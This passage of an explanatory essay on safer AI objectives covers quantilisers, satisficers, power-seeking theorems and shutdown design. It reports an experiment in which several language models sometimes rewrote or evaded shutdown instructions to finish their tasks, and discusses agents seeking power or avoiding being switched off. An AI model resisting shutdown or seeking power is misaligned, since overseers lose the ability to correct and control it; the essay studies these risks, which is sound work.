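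However, step 3 limits unlikely good outcomes just as much as unlikely bad ones. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using a language model to imitate what a good person would do, taking several samples and returning the one with the best score. A single sample is no more powerful than a random good person, so it is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry. If only one human plan in a billion would solve such a problem, q must be 2 in a billion or less for the agent to have at least a 50 per cent chance of finding it. The bound would then be too weak to offer much assurance, because it would allow at least 500 million times as much expected harm as the trusted distribution.

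Taylor also found that quantilisers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. Suppose a person's decisions do 6 units of good and 5 units of harm on average, so they are slightly beneficial overall. With q at 0.01, the harm could rise to 500 units. The good might not rise with it, because the score may not measure that good.

It is also an open problem how to train a quantiliser, according to a contributor to a discussion published by Forethought. He compares a quantiliser with an AI system for which each extra unit of resources matters less than the one before, and which therefore prefers a safe moderate gain to a risky large one. He notes that this kind of caution, unlike quantilising, is compatible with maximising expected utility.

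### What happens over many choices

The calculation so far covers one decision. Suppose the agent makes 100 separate decisions, each with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. For a person whose risk is 1 in 10,000 per decision, the chance would be about 1 per cent.

Quantilising each decision separately can increase the risk even more when harm comes from a combination of decisions. Suppose that opening the upper sluice gate and closing the lower one are each harmless alone, but doing both on the same day floods the town. A person would do each once in 1,000 days, independently, and so both on the same day once in a million days. An agent that quantilises each decision separately with q at 0.01 could do each once in 10 days, and both once in 100 days. That would make the risk 10,000 times as high as the person's, because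 it is multiplied by 1/q, or 100, for each decision. With three decisions, the factor could be a million.

The agent could instead quantilise only once, over complete plans for the day that cover every gate and what to do if something breaks. The risk of flooding the town would then be at most 1 in 10,000. But this requires a trusted distribution of complete plans, and the agent would be less effective, because it would choose from the best 1 per cent once instead of at every step.

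### Power-seeking without maximising

Many AI researchers expect capable agents to seek power, for instance by gaining resources or avoiding being switched off, because power is useful for most goals. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that some agents that don't maximise also tend to seek power, so satisficing doesn't necessarily remove this major source of danger.

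Their introductory example is the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes score 10, 5 and 0, in any of the six possible orders. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random from the two outcomes that score at least 3.

| Agent | Orders in which survival is more likely than death | Orders in which they are equally likely | Orders in which death is more likely |
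|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisficer | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The satisficer always survives when death has a score of 0, and otherwise survives half the time. Its average chance of survival over all six orders is two thirds. The maximiser and an agent that ignores the scores and chooses at random have the same average, because two of the three outcomes require the player to stay alive.

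The general theorem extends this counting argument. Suppose one set of outcomes contains *n* copies of another, and we shuffle any given assignment of scores among the outcomes. The shuffles that make the agent more likely to choose from the larger set outnumber those that favour the smaller set by at least *n* to one. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for satisficers and for several other kinds of agent, including one that *minimises* its score. Since an agent with more power can usually reach more outcomes, most ways of assigning scores favour keeping power.

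The theorem is about most possible scores, but designers don't choose a score at random. If they score being switched off above the threshold, a satisficer has an advantage over a maximiser that doesn't show up in the averages. Suppose ten outcomes pass the threshold, including being switched off, and the satisficer picks one at random with equal chances. It lets people switch it off one time in ten, whereas a maximiser does so only if no other outcome scores higher. The satisficer still avoids being switched off nine times out of ten, so it needs a better way of choosing among satisfactory outcomes.

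Turner and Tadepalli's result for quantilisers assumes that the agent's starting distribution makes every outcome equally likely, whereas Taylor's safety guarantee relies on a distribution of trusted actions. If a person in the agent's position would resist being switched off once in 10,000 times, a quantiliser based on that person's behaviour, with q at 0.01, would resist at most once in 100, however many outcomes it could reach by staying on. The result is compatible with Taylor's bound, but it shows that quantilising gives no protection if the starting distribution isn't itself cautious.

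It is also unclear how well theorems of this kind apply to real systems. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, says that the theorems rest on fairly specific assumptions about the agent's goals and the decisions it faces. He cites two recent critics, Gallow and Thorstad, who doubt that there is yet a good argument for a general tendency to seek power. He concludes that the idea contains some truth but may not predict much, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. He expects it to predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Tarsney's framework assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, so it covers the agent with a capped score but not the one that accepts any plan above a threshold.

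### Adding constraints

Even a modest task can give an agent a reason to resist being switched off. Schlatter and colleagues tested this with language models, in an experiment that Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) describe in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. In a simplified version of the set-up, a model has three tasks and is warned during the first that it will be shut down when it starts the second. Some models allowed the shutdown, but others, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes rewrote or got round the shutdown instruction so that they could finish. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though developers generally use the system prompt for instructions that should take precedence.

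The task list was short and finite, so a bounded task is not enough to make a model accept interruption. But the experiment didn't compare a satisficing objective with a maximising one, and it doesn't show that the models were maximising anything.

Benavoli and colleagues trace the theoretical problem to the principle that an act which maximises expected utility is always permissible. If evading the shutdown instruction has the highest expected utility, the agent may do it. They propose giving the instruction *lexical priority* over the task. The agent would compare its options first by whether they obey the instruction and would consider the task only to break ties, so no amount of success at the task could justify disobedience. The priority has to depend on what the human says, because an agent that always preferred to shut down would try to get someone to press the button. Benavoli and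 colleagues admit that an agent would find this dependence hard to learn from examples of human preferences.

Strict priority causes problems when nothing is certain. If guarding the button all day would reduce the chance of missing a shutdown signal from one in a billion to one in two billion, the agent would have to guard it and would never get to filling sandbags.

A capped score is a less drastic solution. If the task is worth at most 100 points, a 200-point penalty for disobeying is always large enough to prevent deliberate disobedience. The agent could still accept a tiny risk of missing a signal, since a one-in-a-billion risk would barely lower its expected score.

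A penalty works less well for an agent that accepts any score above a threshold, just as counting Ann's death as an extra loss for Ben didn't always protect her. With a threshold of 90 and no cap on the score, an agent that filled 400 bags by ignoring a shutdown instruction would still have 200 points after the penalty, so it could accept that plan. The designers should therefore exclude forbidden plans first and apply the threshold only to the rest.

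Designers also have to know what to forbid. According to one reply to Armstrong, making a satisficer safe is probably as hard as writing a safe score for a maximiser. A more hopeful reply suggests giving the agent many targets at once, covering hundreds of things people care about. With more targets, anything the designers forgot is more likely to be connected to something they remembered. For example, an agent that had to keep the hospital running would leave its generator alone, even if nobody had mentioned generators. A quantiliser needs no list, but it avoids only the side effects that people rarely cause.

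### Choosing the threshold

Moral theories struggled to justify putting the threshold in one place rather than another. AI designers do have a reason, because they want the agent to stop before a higher score starts to make things worse. But Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate this point in advance, and they conclude that general-purpose AI systems need a principled limit on how strongly developers optimise them. If they are right, nobody can be sure that a particular limit is low enough, which is a reason to set the threshold well below the best available score.

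Designers of a quantiliser can calculate its threshold, q, from the risk they will accept. If the trusted distribution has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster and they will accept 1 in 1,000, they can set q at 0.1 or higher. This requires an estimate of how often people cause disasters, which will be unreliable for disasters that have never happened. If the agent makes 100 such decisions, the total risk would be about 1 in 100 even with q at 1, where the agent copies a person exactly. No value of q would be safe enough, so the designers would have to start from more cautious behaviour or let the agent make fewer decisions.
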